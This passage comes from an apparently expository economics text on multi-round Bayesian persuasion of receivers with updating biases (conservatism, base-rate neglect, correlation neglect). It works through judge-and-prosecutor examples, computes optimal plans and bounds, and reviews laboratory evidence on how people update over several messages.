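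Base-rate neglect lacks the property, and under it a compulsory extra round can hurt the sender. Suppose a judge with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ needs a belief of 0.7 to convict and starts at 0.9. One empty message lowers her belief to 0.75, and she still convicts everyone. A second lowers it to 0.63, and she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor has to send two messages, he does best to leave the first empty and use the second to clear about a quarter of the innocent defendants. The judge then convicts 97.4% of defendants, 2.6 points fewer than with one empty message.

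This danger doesn't appear in Proposition 1 because the judge's belief starts below 0.5 and he convicts at 0.5, so a drift towards even odds can only help the prosecutor. A sender who already has the receiver's support should expect the drift to work against him.

### Correlation neglect

The receivers discussed so far misjudge how much to learn from a signal. A receiver with correlation neglect understands each signal correctly but treats the signals as independent given the state. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a sender who designs many signals together for such a receiver.

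The simplest way to exploit her is to send her copies of the same result. In the original example, with a prior of 0.3, the prosecutor runs one experiment and has $m$ witnesses report the result. The judge counts it $m$ times, so each report can be weaker. The experiment can give signal g for all guilty defendants and a share $(3/7)^{1/m}$ of innocent ones. The conviction rate is 60% with one report, 76% with two and 94% with ten, and it approaches 100% as $m$ grows.

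Copies are enough for a sender who wants the same belief in every state. Levy and colleagues also consider a sender who wants the receiver to be wrong. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, and this sender wants the judge to put a probability of at least 2/3 on the false answer. With one signal he succeeds at most a third of the time, because a Bayesian who is at least 2/3 sure is wrong at most a third of the time. Copies can't raise his success rate above a half, because any result the judge reads as evidence of guilt must occur more often when the defendant is guilty.

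The sender can do better by planning how the witnesses disagree. For example, he can use three witnesses who are each right two times in three. If the defendant is guilty, then half the time all three point to guilt, and half the time one points to guilt and two to innocence. Each witness is still right with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so the judge has no reason to question any of them individually. When two of them point to innocence and one to guilt, she treats the three as independent and puts the probability of guilt at 1/3. If the sender uses the mirror image of this plan for innocent defendants, he misleads her half the time.

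If she understood the plan, she would never be wrong, because a two-to-one split in favour of innocence occurs only when the defendant is guilty.

With ten witnesses who are each right 60% of the time, he can mislead her two times in three. If the defendant is guilty, all ten say so with probability 1/3, and exactly four say so with probability 2/3. When six say innocent and four say guilty, her belief in guilt is about 0.31. Levy and colleagues prove that, with enough signals, the sender can choose a target belief for each state and bring the receiver arbitrarily close to it with probability approaching 1. As the signals become less informative, he has more freedom to arrange them without changing how reliable each one is. Because she thinks they are independent, a slight imbalance among many weak signals can change her belief substantially.

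A receiver with correlation neglect reaches the same belief whatever order the signals arrive in, even if they all arrive at once. Azrieli and Das stress the contrast with their own model, in which the receiver misjudges even a single signal and the sender exploits her by choosing later experiments in response to earlier results. With only one signal, a receiver with correlation neglect is an ordinary Bayesian, so the sender needs several signals that she regards as separate, but he doesn't need to spread them over time.

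Levy and colleagues describe their result as a worst case because the sender can commit to any arrangement of any number of signals, and the receiver suspects no connection between them. They leave open how far the sender could mislead a receiver who suspects that some of the signals are connected.

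## Compute and bound the gain from extra rounds

The results so far show when extra rounds help, but not how large the gain can be. With the conservative judge (w = 0.5, prior 0.25), a second attempt after each failure raised the conviction rate from 33.3% to 34.7%. Finding the best two-round plan requires a method that tracks two beliefs.

### Why one graph is not enough

Concavification can fail over several rounds because the same sender belief can occur with different receiver beliefs. If the receiver would act differently at those beliefs, the graph would need two heights at the same point.

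The remedy is to follow both beliefs. Let $q$ be the sender's probability of guilt and $r$ the receiver's. Let $V_0(q,r)$ be the payoff the sender expects if he stops there, and $V_n(q,r)$ the most he can get with $n$ rounds left. Then

$$V_n(q,r)=\sup_{\pi}\sum_s P_q(s)\,V_{n-1}(q_s,r_s).$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all experiments, including uninformative ones, and $P_q(s)$ is the probability of signal $s$ under the sender's belief $q$. After signal $s$, the sender's belief becomes $q_s$ by Bayes' rule, and the receiver's becomes $r_s=w\,r+(1-w)B(r,s)$, where $B(r,s)$ is the Bayesian update of $r$ on $s$. The receiver's belief affects her final action but not how often each signal occurs.

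For a Bayesian receiver, $r$ is a fixed function of $q$, even if her prior differs from the sender's, so one graph is enough.

Each step of the recursion is still a concavification. From a given pair $(q,r)$ with $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, the sender's next belief determines the signal's likelihood ratio, which determines the receiver's next belief. We can therefore plot the payoff against the sender's next belief and evaluate the graph's concave envelope at $q$, but we need a new graph for every pair.

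Kobayashi uses a shortcut for two rounds. After the first message, $r$ depends only on the prior and $q$, so the best payoff from the last round is a function of $q$ alone. We find that function by concavification, then concavify again to choose the first experiment.

This also explains why the prosecutor gains from a second round when the judge neglects base rates (α < 1) but not when she overweights her prior (α > 1). In the range where conviction is still uncertain, the function from the first step is concave if α < 1, so he should leave the first message empty. If α > 1, the function is convex, so he should split the judge's belief at once.

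With three or more rounds, $r$ can depend on the whole route, so the shortcut fails. For two states, we can still compute $V_n$ numerically on a grid of pairs. Each extra state adds two dimensions to the grid, one for each player. Azrieli and Das consider the optimum hard to find even in very simple environments, and instead look for policies that beat a single experiment.

### The best two-round investigation

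The conservative judge enters the last round with a belief $r$ below 0.5. She convicts if $0.5r+0.5B$ is at least 0.5, where $B$ is the posterior of a Bayesian who starts at $r$, so the signal must raise $B$ to at least $1-r$. The odds must then rise from $r/(1-r)$ to at least $(1-r)/r$, which takes a likelihood ratio of at least $((1-r)/r)^2$.

The prosecutor wants this signal to come up as often as possible. He therefore gives it to every guilty defendant and to a share $(r/(1-r))^2$ of the innocent. By his own belief $q$, the chance of conviction is

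$$V_1(q,r)=q+(1-q)\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^2.$$

If $r$ is already 0.5 or more, he stops and gets 1.

Now go back to the first round. Both players start at 0.25. If the first signal takes the prosecutor to $q$, it takes the judge to $r=0.125+0.5q$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$V_1=q+(1-q)\left(\frac{1+4q}{7-4q}\right)^2$$

for $q$ up to 0.75, and 1 above that. The graph starts at 1/49 when $q=0$. It bends upwards until $q$ is about 0.46 and downwards from there to 0.75. The taut string therefore leaves the graph at $q=0$ and touches it again where the straight line from that point is steepest:

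| Upper belief $q$ | $V_1$ | Slope of the line from $q=0$ | Height of the line at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.680 | 1.319 | 0.350 |
| 0.615 | 0.839 | 1.330 | 0.353 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.306 | 0.347 |

The last row is the plan we started with, under which 17/49 of defendants (34.7%) are convicted. The best plan uses a lower first-round target belief, about 0.615, and raises this to 35.3%.

Out of 100 defendants, the first experiment incriminates all 25 guilty ones and about 15.7 of the 75 innocent ones. The judge's belief that these defendants are guilty rises to 0.43, which is too low for her to convict any of them yet. The second experiment incriminates the 25 guilty defendants again, along with 9.1 of the innocent ones, and she convicts them. The other 59.3 defendants are certainly innocent, but the prosecutor tries again with them and gets 1.2 convictions.

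Those 1.2 convictions are most of the gain over a single experiment. The other 0.8 or so come from defendants who do badly twice, because two bad results in a row move a conservative receiver further than the same evidence in one report. The two results together are 8.25 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. To have the same effect, a single report would have to be nine times as likely for a guilty defendant.

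The gain is still only two percentage points. The design matters more than the number of attempts. If the prosecutor instead ran the best single experiment and tried again after every failure, without limit, he would get only 35.1%.

### A sender who is paid by belief

The linear example has simpler arithmetic and a larger gain. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the receiver is conservative with w = 0.5, and the sender's payoff equals the receiver's final belief that the state is 1. With one round, the sender's expected payoff is 0.5 whatever signal he chooses.

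With two rounds, we need to know how the sender expects a new experiment to change the belief of a receiver who disagrees with him. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that if two Bayesians have different priors, each expects information to bring the other's belief closer to his own prior on average. He expects a more informative experiment to bring it closer, and under full disclosure he expects the other's average belief to equal his own prior.

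So with one round left, a sender whose belief is above the receiver's should reveal everything, which by his calculation makes the average of $B$ equal to $q$. If his belief is below hers, he should reveal nothing and leave $B$ at $r$. Since she moves halfway,

$$V_1(q,r)=\frac{r+\max(q,r)}{2}.$$

After a first message, $r=0.25+0.5q$. Substituting this gives a piecewise linear graph that rises from 0.25 at $q=0$ to 0.5 at $q=0.5$, then more steeply to 0.875 at $q=1$. The graph is convex, so the best first experiment reveals the state, and the two-round optimum is (0.25 + 0.875)/2 = 0.5625. This is the selective repetition described earlier.

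If the sender repeats the good news without limit, the receiver's belief approaches 1 in state 1 and stays at 0.25 in state 0, so his payoff approaches 0.625. Azrieli and Das show that he can do better by adding an opening experiment, which gives a good result with certainty in state 1 and with probability $c$ in state 0. After a bad result, the receiver's belief is 0.25 and the sender stops. After a good one, her belief rises to $0.25+0.5/(1+c)$, and he continues with the reveal-and-repeat policy.

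The opening makes no difference in state 1, where her belief still approaches 1. In state 0, it means that she hears the final bad news from a higher starting point. Her average belief in that state becomes

$$(1-c)\times0.25+c\left(0.125+\frac{0.25}{1+c}\right),$$

which is largest at $c=\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.414. It then equals 0.271 instead of 0.25, and the sender's payoff is about 0.636 (Azrieli and Das give 0.635).

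A second opening experiment of the same kind raises the payoff to 0.640. We can also find where this leads if the sender uses very many openings, each of which exposes only a few of the state-0 cases. Let $m$ be the share of these cases he has not yet exposed. The evidence so far has a likelihood ratio of $1/m$. When the steps are tiny, moving halfway each time is the same as halving the change in log-odds, so the receiver's odds are $1/\sqrt m$ and her belief is $1/(1+\sqrt m)$. The next case he exposes leaves her at half that belief. Averaging over all the state-0 cases gives

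$$\int_0^1\frac{dm}{2(1+\sqrt m)}=1-\ln2\approx0.307,$$

and his payoff approaches (1 + 0.307)/2 = 0.653.

Small steps help the prosecutor even more. He can clear innocent defendants a few at a time. The judge's belief about the rest slowly rises, and when he clears someone her belief about that person falls by half. He then starts again with that defendant from the lower belief. Let $W(r)$ be the chance that an innocent defendant is eventually convicted if the judge's belief is $r$. If each step clears a small share $h$ of the innocent, her belief about the others rises by about $\tfrac12r(1-r)h$. For the chance of conviction to be the same before and after the step, we need

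$$r(1-r)\,W'(r)=2\,[W(r)-W(r/2)],\qquad W(0.5)=1.$$

Solving this numerically gives $W(0.25)\approx0.211$. All the guilty are convicted, so the total conviction rate approaches 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.211 = 40.8%. This improves on ordinary retrying because many failures now come late. If the prosecutor clears a defendant when the judge's belief is 0.48, the belief drops to 0.24, close to the initial 0.25, whereas failing the single experiment would lower it to 0.125.

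### How much could any policy gain?

Suppose the state is 0 and the receiver is Bayesian. Each signal multiplies her odds on state 1 by $\pi(s\mid1)/\pi(s\mid0)$. In state 0, signal $s$ occurs with probability $\pi(s\mid0)$, so the average multiplier is the sum of $\pi(s\mid1)$ over the signals that can occur, which is at most 1. Her odds therefore cannot rise on average. Her belief in the false state is a concave function of these odds, so it cannot rise on average either.

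Azrieli and Das observe that the same holds for a conservative receiver, because her new belief is a fixed mixture of her old belief and the Bayesian one. Applying this to each round, we find that no policy can raise her average belief in a false state above her prior, no matter how long it runs or when the sender stops.

In the linear example, the receiver's belief is at most 1 in state 1 and averages at most 0.5 in state 0. The sender's expected payoff is therefore at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

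The bound for the judge also needs Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. Her belief that a defendant is guilty averages at most 0.25 across innocent defendants, so it can reach 0.5 for at most half of them. Even if she convicts every guilty defendant, the overall conviction rate cannot exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

| | Judge, prior 0.25 | Linear payoff, prior 0.5 |
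|---|---|---|
| Best single experiment | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Best two-round plan | 0.353 | 0.5625 |
| Many small steps (limit) | 0.408 | 0.653 |
| Upper bound | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian receiver, any number of rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The true optimum lies between the third and fourth rows. The bounds are probably loose. To reach 0.75, the sender would have to convince the receiver completely in state 1 without lowering her average belief in state 0, and any signal that changes her belief lowers that average. The bounds also do not depend on w, so they are the same even for a receiver who is almost Bayesian.

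Even the small-step plan recovers less than half of the convictions the prosecutor loses because of the judge's bias, since a Bayesian judge would convict 50% of the time. The bound of 62.5% is too loose to rule out a plan that exceeds 50%. In the linear example, the sender already gains more from the conservative receiver than he could from a Bayesian one.

The argument depends on the anchor moving. With a fixed anchor, a receiver who has fallen below her original prior is pulled back up at the next message, so her average belief in a false state can rise. That is how the prosecutor could eventually convict nearly everyone. Base-rate neglect breaks the bound in a similar way, because an empty message can raise the judge's belief in guilt. Under correlation neglect there is no such limit, and the sender can produce almost any beliefs he wants.

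### What the sender has to know

All these calculations assume that the sender knows the receiver's updating rule, an assumption Kobayashi states explicitly. In the linear example, the sender doesn't need to know w exactly, because repeating good news helps for every w strictly between 0 and 1. The prosecutor has much less room for error because he aims for a belief of exactly 0.5.

Suppose he designs for w = 0.5 but the judge's true w is 0.55. The best single experiment then leaves her at 0.475 after a bad result, so she acquits everyone. The best two-round plan also brings her no higher than 0.475 and gets no convictions. He could instead design a single experiment for w = 0.55, which would get 31.0% convicted for any w up to that level. But this safety margin lowers the conviction rate by 2.3 percentage points, more than the 2.0 he could gain from a second round if he knew w.

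De Clippel and Zhang show that concavification still works for one round when the sender is unsure about the rule but can assign probabilities to the possible rules. He averages his payoff over those rules and concavifies the result. If w is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the prosecutor does best by designing for the more stubborn judge, which gives him 28.6%. He would average 33.0% if he could find out w first.

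With several rounds, the recursion needs a separate receiver belief for each possible w. The prosecutor can't narrow down w before the end, because the judge does nothing informative until then.

But he may be able to learn w from her earlier cases. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, study an observer who knows that an agent updates conservatively but does not know w, and who sees only her actions. To test whether w is above a threshold, the observer designs a signal that would leave an agent with w exactly at the threshold indifferent between two actions. The real agent's choice then shows which side of the threshold her w is on.

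For the judge and a threshold of 0.5, this test is the prosecutor's best single experiment. If she convicts after the incriminating signal, her w is at most 0.5, and if she acquits, it is at least 0.5. The signal comes up for one defendant in three, so the test takes three cases on average, each with a new defendant and the same prior. Chen and colleagues prove that no adaptive design is faster. Each repeat of the test with a new threshold can halve the range of possible w. If w is below 2/3, five tests would place it in an interval about 0.02 wide, after at most 20 cases on average. If w is above 2/3, even proof of guilt would not make her convict, so we can't tell from her decisions how far above it w is.

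Knowing w is still not enough, because such tests use one message per case and cannot show how the judge combines several. If w = 0.5 but she under-reacts once to all the evidence together, she acquits everyone under the best two-round plan, because the two incriminating results, with a combined likelihood ratio of 8.25, raise her belief only to 0.492. The simpler 17/49 plan would still get 33.3% convicted, since its first experiment is strong enough on its own. A prosecutor who is unsure how she combines messages might therefore prefer the simpler plan, which gives up only 0.6 percentage points if her anchor does move.

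## Measure how people update over several messages

The gain from extra rounds depends on whether the grouping of evidence affects the receiver's final belief, where her bias pulls her, and whether an empty message changes her belief. We can't learn all this from her reaction to one message, but we can find out by giving people the same evidence in different arrangements and asking what they believe.

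### What to ask

Suppose a patient has a 0.3 probability of having a genetic disorder. A laboratory test comes out positive for 80% of people with the disorder and 10% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a negative one 2/9. We assign people at random to see one of the following sets of results, and pay them for accuracy. The updating rules from earlier sections predict these beliefs, with w = 0.5 for the three conservative receivers:

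| Evidence | Bayes | Grether (α = 1, β = 0.5) | Moving anchor | Fixed anchor | One-time bias | Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.774 | 0.548 | 0.537 | 0.537 | 0.537 | 0.840 |
| Positive, then negative | 0.432 | 0.364 | 0.371 | 0.252 | 0.366 | 0.337 |
| Negative, then positive | 0.432 | 0.364 | 0.425 | 0.479 | 0.366 | 0.753 |
| Both at once | 0.432 | 0.364 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.538 |
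| Empty message | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.396 |
| Positive, then empty | 0.774 | 0.548 | 0.537 | 0.419 | 0.537 | 0.696 |

Comparing the three rows that contain both results tests divisibility. A divisible rule gives the same belief in all three, so any difference shows that the receiver's rule isn't divisible. A receiver who under-reacts once, to the combined evidence, also passes, but this isn't a problem, because a sender can't gain by releasing information to her in stages either.

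An empty message after the positive result tests whether the receiver's anchor moves. Her belief stays at 0.537 if the anchor moves and falls back towards the original 0.3 if it is fixed. An empty message at the start detects drift, since only a receiver with base-rate neglect reacts to it. Her belief drifts towards 0.5, so this test requires a prior other than 0.5.

Another comparison tests whether she carries forward only her latest belief. If she reaches 0.537 after a positive result, the experimenter can give her a new problem with a stated prior of 0.537 and show her a negative result in both problems. Under a moving anchor, her two answers should match.

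Asking people for their belief after the first message may change how they respond to the second, so one group should report a belief only at the end, as a judge does. In a 1969 card experiment by Beach and Wise, asking earlier made no major difference to the final answers.

### Two laboratory results

The example comes from *Simultaneous versus sequential information processing* (2011), in which Hoffman, Kagel and Levin gave it to 167 students in economics classes at Ohio State University. Every student learned of one positive and one negative result. One group received both results together. The other group received them two weeks apart in the story and gave an estimate after each. The experimenters paid a random tenth of the students up to $10 per estimate, depending on accuracy.

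| Group | Average after first result | Correct | Average after both | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once (53 students) | – | – | 0.433 | 0.432 |
| Positive first (56) | 0.605 | 0.774 | 0.367 | 0.432 |
| Negative first (58) | 0.296 | 0.087 | 0.475 | 0.432 |

The two orders led to significantly different averages, so at least some students were neither using a divisible rule nor under-reacting once to the total. The later result counted for more, as it does under both a moving and a fixed anchor. The comparison with simultaneous results is less clear, because neither order differed significantly from it on a t-test, but the positive-first group did on a rank test.

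The positive-first group's estimates are weak evidence that the anchor moves. If each student had applied Bayes' rule to her own first estimate, the final average would have been 0.330. A fixed anchor at 0.3 would pull the average below that, and a moving anchor, which averaged 0.605, would pull it above. The actual average was 0.367, only about one standard error (0.034) above 0.330. The negative-first group's estimates can't distinguish the two anchors, because their average after one result was almost the same as the prior.

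Conservative updating fits these students badly in other ways. The first positive result moved the average about two-thirds of the way to the correct belief, while the first negative result hardly moved it. Hoffman and colleagues attribute that difference to sampling. When students got both results at once, their average answer showed no under-reaction, although individual answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.90.

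### Average reactions to evidence

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the 1960s, usually with poker chips drawn from one of two bags. In a typical problem, one bag has 70% red chips and the other 70% blue, and someone draws eight red and four blue chips from one of them. Most people put the probability that it is the mostly red bag at 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%.

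Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, combined the results of many such experiments and estimated the exponents of Grether's rule. Both would be 1 for a Bayesian:

| Presentation | Weight on the signal (β) | Weight on the prior (α) |
|---|---|---|
| All signals at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All at once, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| One after another | 0.53 | 0.88 |

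The last row averages studies whose estimates ranged from 0.25 to 1.23 for β and from 0.51 to 1.88 for α. People usually under-react to signals and neglect their priors, but how much they do so varies widely between experiments.

How much a sender gains from an extra message depends heavily on which row is used. The earlier prosecutor, for example, faces a judge with base-rate neglect and a prior of 0.2, and can send an empty message before his experiment. That message raises his conviction rate from 28.0% to 30.6% under the exponents for signals that arrive one after another, and from 37% to 61% under those for paid participants who saw everything at once. The smaller increase is more relevant because its exponents come from people who updated repeatedly from their own beliefs.

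Estimating a single β also hides how β varies between signals, which matters because Grether's rule with α = 1 is divisible only if β is the same for every signal. Benjamin finds that β falls as each signal becomes more diagnostic and as the sample grows. In a set of questions by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people saw cards from a deck that was two-thirds one kind or two-thirds the other. After a 4–2 split the median answer was 68% (the correct answer is 80%), and after a 40–20 split it was 70% (the correct answer is almost exactly 100%). Someone who reacted to each of ten 4–2 splits as these people reacted to one would end above 99.9%. Few results are as extreme as Kahneman and Tversky's, but the general pattern favours a sender who breaks strong evidence into pieces. Conservative updating also implies that people under-react most to the strongest signals.

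Two studies in Benjamin's review tested grouping more directly. Kraemer and Weber (2004) showed people five signals either as one mixed sample or as two batches, one supporting each side. Average beliefs differed slightly between the two formats. Shu and Wu (2003) found that people who saw ten signals one at a time ended with different beliefs from those who saw them in twos or fives. Benjamin tentatively concludes that people update after each batch. This counts against a one-time bias but doesn't establish which anchor people use.

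In several experiments on order, the latest signals had more influence than those in the middle, which is consistent with either anchor. Other experiments found that the earliest signals had more influence than the middle ones, which neither anchor explains. Benjamin knows of no experiment designed to measure both effects at once.

### What people remember of the evidence

Azrieli and Das assume that the receiver's latest belief sums up everything she has learned. Sarnoff tested this on 240 people recruited online, 60 in each of four treatments. Participants guessed which of two decks was in use, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. They drew four cards, one at a time, and stated a belief after each. They then did one-card problems with stated priors, so that Sarnoff could compare each answer in a sequence with the same person's one-card answer from the same starting belief.

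In the two treatments where both decks were equally likely at the start, beliefs were higher after a sequence of four cards than in the matching one-card problem. When three of the four cards were blue, including the last, the gap averaged 6.9 percentage points when the decks were 60% one colour and 13.6 points when they were 80%.

None of the three conservative procedures explains this. A moving anchor predicts no gap, and a fixed anchor predicts a gap in the other direction. Suppose someone with w = 0.5 has reached a belief of 0.6 and draws another blue card from a 60% deck. With a fixed anchor, she would move to 0.646 if 0.6 were a stated prior, but in the sequence the pull back toward 0.5 would leave her at 0.596. A one-time bias predicts the same belief after three blue cards and one orange as after two blue cards, because the two sets are equally informative. With the 60% decks, most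 participants' beliefs were about 7 points higher after the four cards.

Sarnoff suggests that people look at the whole set of cards and treat more cards as stronger evidence, even when the extra cards cancel out. This is compatible with Benjamin's conclusion that people fail to treat a sequence as one sample, because they may use the whole history but use it differently from evidence that arrives together.

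Sarnoff's screen displayed all the cards drawn so far but not the participant's earlier answers, which made the evidence easier to return to than the last belief. Participants were therefore in a position closer to that of a judge with the case file at hand than to that of a voter who half remembers last month's advertisement. The moving anchor may describe the voter better.

Participants also differed in how they treated conflicting evidence. With the 60% decks, 33 of 47 people showed no order effect. The other 14 over-reacted when the last card went against the rest. After three blue cards and then an orange one, their average belief in the blue deck was 38 points lower than when the orange card came earlier, and they often favoured the wrong deck. With the 80% decks, 11 of 48 people over-reacted in this way.

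A sender can't choose his results, but he can stop after a favourable one. A second attempt works best on this minority, but only if he stops at once, because their beliefs largely recovered after the next card.

### Repetition in choices and discussions

The two studies that Azrieli and Das cite on timing and repetition come from outside the tradition of experiments with chips and cards. In one of them, *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) ordered product information so that one of two brands took an early lead. People then judged the later information in that brand's favour and chose it more often, in one study even when it was the inferior brand. The first message therefore affected how people read later ones, whereas with either anchor the later message tends to count for more.

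The other study, Schulz-Hardt, Giersiepen and Mojzisch (2016), *Preference-consistent information repetitions during discussion*, found that repeating the information in favour of one option made people rate that option higher and choose it more often. In the face-to-face experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Be More Persuasive, Repeat Yourself*, about 100 students each discussed two equally good job applicants with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner repeated four facts in favour of one applicant. Nearly 70% of students switched when the facts favoured the applicant they had not chosen, compared with 2% when the facts favoured their original choice.

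This effect is large, but it is weak evidence about anchors. The repeated facts were copies rather than new tests, so a conservative receiver who recognised them would have had no reason to change his belief. In a related experiment with about 300 students, people did not remember the repeated facts any better. The researchers think that people took the repetition as a sign of what their partner wanted. A receiver already knows what a prosecutor wants, so the prosecutor could not count on the same effect.

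None of these studies has a sender choose between one disclosure and several. They measure how receivers react, so the sender's gain has to be calculated. Measuring it directly could be expensive. For the conservative judge with a prior of 0.25, the best two-round plan raises the conviction rate by only two percentage points, and an experiment would need about 9,000 verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. It would be cheaper to test the step the gain depends on, by showing people an exonerating result followed by an incriminating one and asking for a verdict.

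### An average can hide the receivers

Benjamin reports that between a third and a half of participants do not change their beliefs at all after a given signal, which affects how a sender should interpret an average change in belief.

Suppose that half of an audience is Bayesian and the other half never changes its mind. After any single message, the average belief is halfway between the prior and the correct posterior, as it is for a conservative receiver with w = 0.5. But extra rounds don't help the sender, because they add nothing with Bayesians and can't change the beliefs of the rest.

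Suppose instead that everyone updates correctly when they pay attention, but each person ignores any given message half the time. From a prior of 0.5, one proof of good news raises the average belief to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.875 by reaching half of those who missed the first. A moving anchor produces the same averages, so a sender whose payoff is proportional to belief gains just as much by repeating only good news. To tell the two audiences apart, the sender has to follow individuals and see whether the same people ignore every message.

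A receiver may also ignore messages because they are too weak. In *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen 2025), the receiver divides the possible beliefs into ranges and holds one typical belief for each. She keeps her current belief if a message would not move a Bayesian out of its range. When she updates after each message, a long series of weak messages may never change her belief, even though the same evidence in one report would. The policies from the previous section that use many small steps would fail with such a receiver.

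Even a sender who knows w may face judges who combine messages in different ways. The best two-round plan gets no convictions from a judge who under-reacts once to the total, while the simpler plan of retrying after a failure still works on her. If some judges are like this and the rest have a moving anchor, all with w = 0.5 and a prior of 0.25, the best two-round plan beats the simpler one only if more than 98% of all the judges have a moving anchor. The evidence so far doesn't justify assuming that so many do.

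### Stakes and experience

The evidence on payment only partly supports the objection that people in laboratories have little reason to think hard and that a judge or an investor would do better. In Benjamin's table, people paid for accuracy under-reacted less to signals but neglected their priors more. For single signals, the average β was 0.70 overall and 0.86 in the paid experiments, which leaves less under-reaction for a sender to exploit. These figures compare different experiments, so payment may not explain the whole difference.

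In Barron's *Belief Updating* (2019), participants started from five different priors, received a sequence of signals and had money at stake. On average they updated almost as Bayes' rule requires, but individuals differed widely, so a sender who could identify the right participants may still have been able to exploit how they updated.

Experience usually reduces the biases without removing them, though Benjamin knows of no systematic overview. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. When Donnell and DuCharme (1975) told participants the correct answer after each of 60 problems, the participants' under-reaction disappeared, mostly within the first ten problems. But they then over-reacted on a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right. They had apparently learned to give more extreme answers rather than to weigh evidence better. More thorough training may be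 more effective. The students in Strub (1969) had spent 114 hours on lectures and exercises in probability, and their final beliefs were close to correct on average.

Familiar settings don't have a consistent effect either. Accounting students under-reacted less when the problem was about accounting. But in an experimental market, people neglected base rates more when they traded stocks than when the same problem involved balls and urns. Base-rate neglect is relatively well documented outside the laboratory, but most other updating biases need more field evidence.

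Almost all of this work asks whether stakes and experience change the size of the bias. A sender who plans several rounds also needs to know whether stakes and experience change what the receiver carries forward from one message to the next. A judge deciding on a long sentence may under-react as much as a student, but she is probably more likely to reread the file, and the prosecutor may then gain nothing from a second attempt to persuade her.
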